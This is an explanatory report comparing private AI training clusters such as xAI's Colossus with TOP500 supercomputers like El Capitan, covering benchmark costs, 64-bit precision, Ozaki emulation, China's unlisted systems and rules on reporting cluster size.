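### Are Colossus and El Capitan comparable?

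*Colossus versus El Capitan*, a post on the mathematician John D. Cook's blog, argues that Colossus 1 and El Capitan are different kinds of machine. It gives Colossus 1 the higher theoretical 64-bit speed but points out that HPL requires more than fast arithmetic. Near the end of a run, each multiplication is small and has to wait for the one before it, so network delays limit the speed. The machine must also run for hours without crashing and produce a correct answer, and a cluster with enough chips to lead the TOP500 could still fail to do either.

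According to the post, Colossus 1 mainly trains AI models, which differ somewhat in design but need similar calculations. El Capitan has to support many kinds of scientific program, which requires a balanced machine that is harder to build. This partly explains why xAI could finish Colossus 1's first phase in 122 days while El Capitan's procurement took years. The post adds that government projects had already paid for some of the development that Colossus 1 relied on. For example, work on Titan, an earlier Oak Ridge supercomputer, contributed to Nvidia's core software.

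AI training also needs tightly connected chips, which weakens the argument about networks. The post itself assumes that Colossus 1 has a lot of bandwidth for combining results from all the chips, which data-parallel training does at every step. Models like DeepSeek-V3 further strain the network because they divide some of their weights into "experts" on different chips and send each token to only a few of them. Nvidia describes the resulting traffic as bursts that collide on shared links, with many chips sometimes sending data to one popular expert at once. Its network spreads packets over all available paths and slows down senders before queues overflow. Nvidia also had to remove the CPUs from the critical path, because small variations in their timing could cause cascading delays in clusters of more than 2,000 GPUs.

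Steps in a training run, unlike those in HPL, stay roughly the same size, so engineers can schedule most communication to happen during arithmetic. Nvidia reports that nearly 100% of the traffic between experts can overlap with computation. HPL's steps keep shrinking until there is too little arithmetic left to hide the communication. Training therefore depends more on bandwidth, while the end of an HPL run depends more on latency. Training can also restart from a saved copy of the model after a failure. Meta's run had hundreds of interruptions in 54 days but still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training.

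A cluster that trains large models well has therefore passed a demanding test of its network, though not the same test as HPL. The post is more convincing on the range of work El Capitan can do. The newest AI chips lack most of the 64-bit speed of earlier ones, and a better network can't restore it. But CHIE-4's HPCG score suggests that B200s, at least, could handle much of the science that depends on memory speed.

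### Clusters and the training runs they serve

Between 2019 and 2025, companies' largest clusters consistently had about ten times the peak performance that their largest training runs required. Pilz and colleagues estimated the required performance by dividing the total number of operations in each run by the run's duration, then by an assumed utilization of 40%. The calculation covers only the final training run, not the experiments that come before it.

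The required performance grew 3.4-fold a year and the performance of the leading clusters grew 3.0-fold, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Total training computation grew faster, at 4.2-fold a year, because runs also became 1.4 times as long each year.

The factor of ten depends on several assumptions. It would fall to about eight if utilization were 33%, as on Nvidia's GB300s. The choice of precision matters more, because the researchers counted each cluster at its fastest precision, which doubles the performance of H100s compared with 16 bits. For models trained at 16 bits, this choice could account for up to half of the apparent surplus.

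Llama 3.1 405B was also well above the trend. By the study's method, training it required a cluster with a peak of 16.4 exaflop/s. Meta's cluster of 24,576 H100s had a peak of 48.6 exaflop/s at 8-bit precision, only three times the requirement, and 1.5 times the requirement at 16-bit precision. The study lists that cluster as the world's largest in June 2024, so a company can use most of its biggest machine for one model.

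The general finding still makes sense, because companies divide their chips among experiments, several models and users' requests, while a TOP500 run uses nearly the whole machine for a few hours. If the factor of ten still applies, the largest current training run would need about a tenth of Colossus 2's peak. That would be roughly 146 exaflop/s at 16 bits, or 3.3 times El Capitan's peak.

### How much of the gap survives measurement

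The gap between private AI clusters and supercomputers is almost as wide in measured performance as in theoretical peak, if efficiency holds up at larger scale. On HPL-MxP, El Capitan reached 38% of its 16-bit peak and CHIE-4 reached 36%. Meta's H100s reached about 40% in training. At similar efficiencies, one of the 110,000-chip clusters at Colossus 2 would be about six times as fast as El Capitan, which is close to the ratio of their theoretical peaks.

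Scaling losses could reduce this lead considerably. Suppose, pessimistically, that a GB300's training speed halves each time the cluster grows eightfold, starting from Nvidia's 1,648 teraflop/s per chip at 1,024 chips. A cluster of 110,000 chips would then sustain about 38 exaflop/s, still more than twice El Capitan's HPL-MxP score. Meta's loss of 7% when it doubled its cluster suggests that the real penalty is much smaller.

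The 33-fold figure for the whole of Colossus 2 has much less support as a measure of speed on a single calculation, because the site's clusters are not known to have worked together on one. It is still a fair measure of how much separate work the site could do at once.

No owner of a private cluster of 100,000 chips or more appears to have published an HPL-MxP score, an MLPerf result for the full cluster, or a sustained training speed together with the number of chips used. Roughly 21,000 B200s would match El Capitan on HPL-MxP at CHIE-4's rate of about 810 teraflop/s per chip. However, El Capitan's HPL-MxP score does not show how fast it would train a large language model. Training the same model on both kinds of machine would give a more direct comparison than any existing result.

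## Why most private clusters are not on the list

Most owners of large AI clusters probably stay off the TOP500 because a ranking would gain them little, so even modest costs and risks are enough to deter them. Hardly any owner has explained its decision, and much of the evidence is indirect. *Colossus versus El Capitan* suggests that some companies may have other priorities, while others may have a network too weak, or a machine too unstable, to produce a good score. These suggestions are inferences from what HPL requires of a machine.

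### The cost of a run

An HPL run takes over the whole machine, and JUPITER's lasted two hours and seven minutes. A run of that length on 100,000 GPUs would use about 212,000 GPU-hours. Cloud companies have typically charged $2 to $4 an hour for an H100 in recent years, so the run would cost about $420,000 to $850,000 in lost rent.

JUPITER's time seems about right for a cluster of this size. Eagle's run on 14,400 H100s took 1,950 seconds, according to Lockwood. A larger machine can hold a larger n × n matrix, and memory use grows with n² while the number of operations grows with n³. If each GPU keeps the same speed and fills the same share of its memory, the running time therefore grows with the square root of the number of GPUs. For 100,000 H100s, that gives 86 minutes. At 45% of Eagle's speed per GPU, the run would take a little over three hours and would still have beaten El Capitan's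 first score.

Failures could add much more, because one broken node can end the run. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a run on 100,000 H100s would be interrupted about every 30 minutes. A run as long as JUPITER's would have a 1.5% chance of finishing, and operators would need about 33 hours of attempts on average to complete one.

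That estimate is probably pessimistic. Some of Meta's interruptions came from software that HPL does not use, and Lockwood's *SC'24 recap* (2024) notes that El Capitan completed a 105-minute run on more than 40,000 chips. Operators can also choose a smaller matrix. Halving its dimension n cuts the work to an eighth, although the machine then runs somewhat less efficiently.

Tuning a machine for HPL can take longer than the run itself. In ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?*, Scott Atchley, chief technology officer of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalls that Frontier was reaching only about half an exaflop/s as the deadline for the June 2022 list approached. The laboratory held daily calls with HPE and AMD until the engineers found the problem, which they fixed with a one-line software change. They then ran HPL overnight.

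The table prices several amounts of time on 100,000 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour.

| Time on the full cluster | Basis | Lost rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 h 26 min | Eagle's run, scaled up | $430,000 |
| 1 h 45 min | El Capitan's first listed run | $525,000 |
| 2 h 7 min | JUPITER's run | $635,000 |
| 4 h 20 min | Aurora's best run | $1.3 million |
| 33 h | Repeated attempts at Meta's failure rate | $9.8 million |
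| 2 weeks | Atchley's two bad weeks | $101 million |

The last row is close to a worst case, because engineers can do much of the tuning on a small part of the machine and Nvidia distributes a version of HPL already tuned for its GPUs. At the estimated $35,000 per chip for Colossus 1, the hardware for a 100,000-GPU cluster would cost about $3.5 billion. One run would cost 0.02% of that, and two weeks would cost about 3%.

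No owner seems to have publicly cited cost as a reason for staying off the list, and the cost looks too small to explain a company's absence on its own. The delay might matter more. xAI built the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, and a two-week delay would have made that 11% longer.

### Secrecy

TOP500 asks submitters for the machine's location, memory and number of processors as well as its benchmark score. Comparing Rmax with Rpeak also gives some idea of how well the network performs. A rival could use this information to estimate how large a model the owner might train next.

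Shah's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024) reports that Nidhi Chappell, a Microsoft vice president responsible for AI infrastructure, told a supercomputing conference in May 2024 that Microsoft was doing "some things at a very large scale" that she could not discuss publicly. This is the closest thing to an explanation from an owner, but she was answering a question about a rumoured $100 billion supercomputer. Her remark is good evidence that Microsoft guards the size of its machines, but only weak evidence that this secrecy keeps them off the list.

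Secrecy is a plausible reason for Google, which seldom gives chip counts for its sites. It isn't a plausible reason for xAI, which advertised the size of Colossus 1, or for Meta, which published the exact number of chips in two clusters and described their networks. Even a secretive owner could submit a result from part of a machine, as Microsoft did with Eagle.

Some companies may worry more about a disappointing score. *SC'23 Recap* (Lockwood, 2023) describes the dilemma Intel and Argonne faced over Aurora. They could wait for the whole machine to work and risk El Capitan overshadowing it on the same list, or submit early and miss the first place that people had long expected. They submitted a run on 51% of the nodes, and the trade press was gloomy about the result. Some readers wondered whether the full machine would need 50 megawatts and still be slower than Frontier. A company that announces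 only a chip count avoids such embarrassment, though no company has admitted to this motive.

### The loss of 64-bit speed

AI developers do not need fast 64-bit arithmetic, and some of the newest chips barely provide it. The table compares clusters of 100,000 chips by theoretical peak performance.

| 100,000 chips of type | 64-bit peak (exaflop/s) | 16-bit peak (exaflop/s) |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 6.7 | 99 |
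| B200 | 4.0 | 225 |
| B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | 0.13 | 250 |
| Rubin | 3.3 | 400 |

The Blackwell Ultra cluster is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 cluster at 16 bits but about 51 times slower at 64 bits. The H100's 64-bit figure assumes that its matrix units run at full speed. TOP500's *Microsoft Azure* gives Eagle a theoretical peak equivalent to 58.8 teraflop/s per GPU, including the CPUs, so 100,000 H100s would probably have a listed peak of about 5.9 exaflop/s.

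If the B300s reached 83% of their peak, as CHIE-4's B200s did, they would score about 0.11 exaflop/s and rank around 27th on the November 2026 list. Even at full theoretical speed, matching LineShine would take about 1.7 million B300s. Some B300 systems also have one Nvidia Grace CPU for every two GPUs. The CPU can do about 3.5 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, more than both GPUs together, so using it could more than double the score.

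Poor 64-bit speed gives owners of B300 clusters a strong reason not to submit them to the TOP500, but this is an inference from the hardware. It also doesn't explain why xAI did not submit Colossus 1 in 2024, when its H100s would have had a good chance of taking first place, or why companies with very large clusters have not submitted them to the mixed-precision HPL-MxP benchmark.

### The Ozaki scheme

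Software can recover much of the missing speed. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, which the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012. It resembles long multiplication. Someone who can only multiply single digits can still work out 47 × 83 by splitting it into 40 × 80, 40 × 3, 7 × 80 and 7 × 3 and adding the results to get 3,901. The Ozaki scheme does this with whole matrices:

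1. Scale each row of the first matrix and each column of the second by a power of two, so that the numbers within it share one exponent.
2. Cut every number into short slices. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, which fit into eight slices of seven bits.
3. Multiply the slices in pairs on the chip's 8-bit integer units. These add up the products in 32 bits, which is enough to keep each sum exact in blocks of up to about 131,000 products.
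4. Shift the partial results into their proper places and add them in 64-bit arithmetic.

Splitting each matrix into eight slices makes 64 pairs to multiply, but 28 of the pairs affect only digits beyond 64-bit accuracy, so the program can skip them. A B200 can perform at most about 4,500 trillion 8-bit integer operations per second. Because the method needs 36 8-bit multiplications for each 64-bit one, that peak is equivalent to 125 teraflop/s at 64 bits, about three times the chip's native speed. In the test by Dongarra and colleagues, emulation roughly doubled a B200's HPL speed. It would help less on a B300, because Nvidia also cut that chip's integer speed. Programmers can use 8-bit floating-point numbers instead, but each one holds fewer significant bits, so the method needs more slices.

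TOP500 bans emulation to keep scores comparable. HPL's formula credits every machine with a fixed number of 64-bit operations, but a machine that emulates those operations with the Ozaki scheme does not perform them. TOP500 bans Strassen's method for a similar reason, explaining that it would distort the true execution rate.

Lockwood objects that the Ozaki scheme solves the equations to the required accuracy. He argues that by banning it, the organisers have made HPL a test of 64-bit hardware instead of how fast a machine solves a problem. He also repeats hearsay that Jack Dongarra, one of the list's long-standing authors, was behind the ban.

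There is still a good argument for the ban. HPL is close to a best case for emulation, partly because its random numbers are mostly similar in size. When the numbers in a row differ greatly in size, the scheme needs more slices to keep the small ones accurate. Specialists are still working out where emulation is reliable enough for science, and HCLH's research workshop programme, *High-Accuracy Computing on Low-Precision Hardware*, includes Ozaki-style schemes among its topics. If the organisers lifted the ban, 100,000 B200s could score up to 6.8 exaflop/s, three times LineShine's result, assuming no loss of speed at scale.

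### How companies put clusters to work

Government laboratories often run HPL to find faults in a new machine before they accept it, so getting a score takes them little extra work. Rick Stevens of Argonne said in 2024 that the laboratory was using HPL to stress Aurora's components, according to Shah.

AI companies tend to skip this stage. Lockwood, who spent years at Microsoft supporting large AI systems, says the biggest builders forgo year-long acceptance tests and treat anything at full scale as production. If a machine turns out badly, they can still find some use for its chips because demand for computing is so high. Lockwood's account is general and does not discuss any company's decision about the TOP500.

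Clusters also change while companies are using them. In May 2024, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft said the company's AI system was "changing every day and every hour", according to Data Center Dynamics. If a site opens in stages, the whole machine may never be complete and idle at a convenient time. Clearing it for a benchmark is even harder once customers or several development teams share it. Russinovich was describing Microsoft's growth, so applying his remark to the TOP500 is an inference.

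Some clusters could not produce a valid score on their AI chips. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have no 64-bit floating-point hardware, and the rules do not allow lower precision. Amazon's New Carlisle site, which has several times been the largest known AI data centre, would therefore have to run HPL on its ordinary processors. This is the most certain of the technical explanations because it follows directly from the chips and the rules.

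TOP500 also limits the systems at a hardware manufacturer's own sites to 5% of that manufacturer's total installed performance, to keep its market statistics representative. Read literally, this rule could exclude most of a very large Google cluster even if its chips were suitable. The organisers don't seem to apply the rule strictly, because they list Microsoft Azure as both the vendor and the owner of Eagle.

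### Why Microsoft submitted Eagle

Microsoft faced few of these obstacles in 2023. Eagle's benchmark run used 7,800 GPU-hours, worth about $23,000 at $3 an hour. Its H100 GPUs were good at 64-bit arithmetic, and Microsoft could keep the size of its full system secret by testing only part of it.

Microsoft also had a service to sell. Lockwood, who worked for Microsoft when Eagle joined the list, writes in *CLSAC talk track* that the company listed the run "as a demonstration of its capability". According to Lockwood, Prabhat Ram, speaking for Microsoft when the organisers presented the list, stressed that Eagle was not a one-off stunt machine. Microsoft had assembled it from the same virtual machines that it rented to customers, and displayed one of the servers at its exhibition stand. ServeTheHome's *Microsoft Azure Eagle is a Paradigm Shifting Cloud Supercomputer* (2023) repeated the point,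 telling readers that the best part was that they could use it.

A high rank can advertise a cloud company to scientists and engineers who rent computers. xAI built Colossus 1 to train its own models, so it had much less reason to impress those customers. Nvidia and SoftBank, which have also submitted AI clusters, both sell computing hardware or services.

The sales motive does not fully explain who submits, since Google, Amazon and Oracle also rent out GPUs but have not submitted anything on Eagle's scale. Microsoft has left Eagle's score unchanged while the machine has fallen from third to seventh. Perhaps one high rank was all it needed. Microsoft had also found in 2020 that it could get publicity by claiming a place in the top five without submitting a result.

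Judging by Eagle, a company will take part when the run is easy and the ranking helps it sell something. Chip makers and cloud companies likewise run MLPerf on only a small part of their hardware and submit the results, which AI customers care about.

### China's unlisted supercomputers

Chinese state centres have withheld results from machines that were probably fast enough to lead the list. In October 2021 The Next Platform reported that two Chinese supercomputers had exceeded an exaflop/s on Linpack, months before Frontier did. China did not announce the machines at the usual conferences, and researchers instead described them in papers about scientific applications.

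In *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, Morgan (2026) identifies the two as OceanLight in Qingdao, with a theoretical peak of about 1.5 exaflop/s, and Tianhe-3A in Guangzhou, with a peak of 2.05 exaflop/s. He strongly suspects that China has several more. If Tianhe-3A reached even 60% of its peak, it would have scored more than 1.2 exaflop/s and beaten Frontier's first result.

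The usual explanation for these absences is American sanctions. In April 2021 the US Commerce Department put several Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. They included the centre in Shenzhen that now runs LineShine. A high rank would have drawn attention to the machines and perhaps to the firms that supplied their parts. The timing fits, but China has not officially given this reason, so it is an inference. Cost and poor 64-bit speed cannot explain the absences, because the centres had already run the benchmark and designed the machines for science.

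China's silence ended in June 2026 with LineShine, which TOP500 described as a "previously unlisted system". Its builders had less to hide, since China controls the whole design, from the processors and network to the storage and system software, according to 翁. LineShine's first place also showed that export controls had not stopped China from building a leading supercomputer. But OceanLight used Chinese processors too, so domestic chips alone don't explain the change of policy. China also remains selective about what it reports. TOP500 noted in November 2026 that nobody had reported another big Chinese system.

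The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois also kept its Blue Waters machine off the list in 2012. William Kramer, who helped to lead the project, argued publicly that the ranking's benchmark was a poor guide to useful performance. Owners have rarely explained such decisions.

### Disagreement over the list's value

Lockwood thinks the TOP500 is losing importance. In his account of the November 2025 list, he writes that China has stopped submitting and that AI and cloud companies "really never started submitting". This is a slight overstatement, since Eagle and several smaller company machines have been listed, but it is true of the largest AI clusters. He doubts that the list has a bright future by 2030 unless the organisers adapt it to how people now use large computers.

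Lockwood also argues that new AI chips are scarce on the list because scientific centres could not get them. Nvidia, he says, was filling orders from large AI companies first. He disputes a suggestion by Erich Strohmaier of the TOP500 that the centres were uneasy about Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Blackwell machines Lockwood found on the list all used eight-GPU servers, and none had the 72-GPU racks that were filling the largest AI data centres.

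A high score has also lost some of its political value. Laboratories once used it to persuade politicians and other funders that they were doing good work. Lockwood argues that politicians now understand "hundreds of thousands of GPUs" or "gigawatts", and a company can quote both without running a benchmark. That opinion fits how xAI and Meta advertise their clusters.

Atchley defended the list in August 2026, telling ITPro that scientific programs on Frontier had themselves exceeded an exaflop/s. He also described how GE and the French company Safran used the machine to study turbulence around a new kind of jet engine too large for any wind tunnel. These examples are good evidence that Frontier is useful, but weaker support for the ranking. They do not show that a machine's place on the list predicts its value to science, and unlisted machines can do the same kind of work.

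The best argument for keeping the list is probably its long record. Shah reports that at a 2024 conference, Kathy Yelick of the University of California called the list "an amazing historical record" but warned laboratories not to use it to choose or design machines. At the same conference, Strohmaier acknowledged a huge market for AI computing "which we are not covering". He said better benchmarks were needed and industry would have to help agree on them.

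Critics also disagree about which machines belong on the list. Morgan thinks the TOP500 includes too many ordinary business clusters. When he analyses it, he leaves out many systems at cloud and telecommunications companies, mainly in China, because he thinks they do no real scientific computing. Lockwood's main criticism is that the list provides little information about the machines companies now build for AI.

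### The transfer to ACM

The family of Hans Meuer, who founded the list with Strohmaier, managed it from his death in 2014 until 2026. In July 2026, ISC High Performance's *ISC 2026 Concludes with Record Attendees and TOP500 Moves to ACM* (2026) announced that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, had taken over. Christine Harvey, who chairs SIGHPC, the ACM's group on high-performance computing, joined the steering committee with Satoshi Matsuoka, Wu Feng and Anders Jensen. Dongarra, Strohmaier and Horst Simon, who ran the list before, remain members. A new technical committee took charge of production starting with the November 2026 edition.

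The announcement mentions no change to the rules, though the new committee may revise the benchmark later. TOP500's 2026 call for entries still required 64-bit arithmetic, excluded emulation, and named Prometeus, the list's former operator, as the body that decided which machines to include.

Allowing the Ozaki scheme would remove one obstacle for owners of B200 clusters but would not give them a reason to submit. Experience with HPL-MxP suggests that a benchmark better suited to their chips would not be enough. An AI test that customers already trusted might attract more companies, though they would probably run it on only parts of their clusters, as they do with MLPerf.

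### Legal reporting of clusters

Submitting a machine to the TOP500 is voluntary, but governments can require disclosure, and the United States briefly planned to do so. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make owners report the existence, location and total computing power of large computing clusters. Until the department wrote its own definition, the order covered machines in a single data centre with network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

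The order set the threshold at 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second but did not specify a precision. Reaching it takes about 50,500 H100s at 8 bits and about 101,000 at 16 bits. The first phase of Colossus 1, with 100,000 H100s, was about twice the threshold at 8 bits but 1% below it at 16 bits. Each of Meta's two clusters from March 2024 was below the threshold at both precisions, as was El Capitan, which reaches about 88 exaflop/s at 8 bits. Colossus 2 now reaches almost 15 times the threshold at 16 bits.

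In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but it had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The policy would probably not have produced a public ranking anyway, because companies would have reported to the government under the Defense Production Act, which restricts the release of confidential business information.

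No current legal requirement appears to produce a public register of AI clusters. California's frontier AI law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations for the computation used to train a model, and the EU's AI Act sets one of 10^25. Both laws place their main duties on the model's developer, who may be renting the hardware. Neither requires the owner of a cluster to publish its size.

EU energy rules require data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report their electricity use and other details. But the EU's database publishes only combined figures, and operators do not have to state how many AI chips they have. In the United States, SpaceX disclosed the chip counts and power of Colossus 2's clusters in its S-1 because securities law required it to inform investors.
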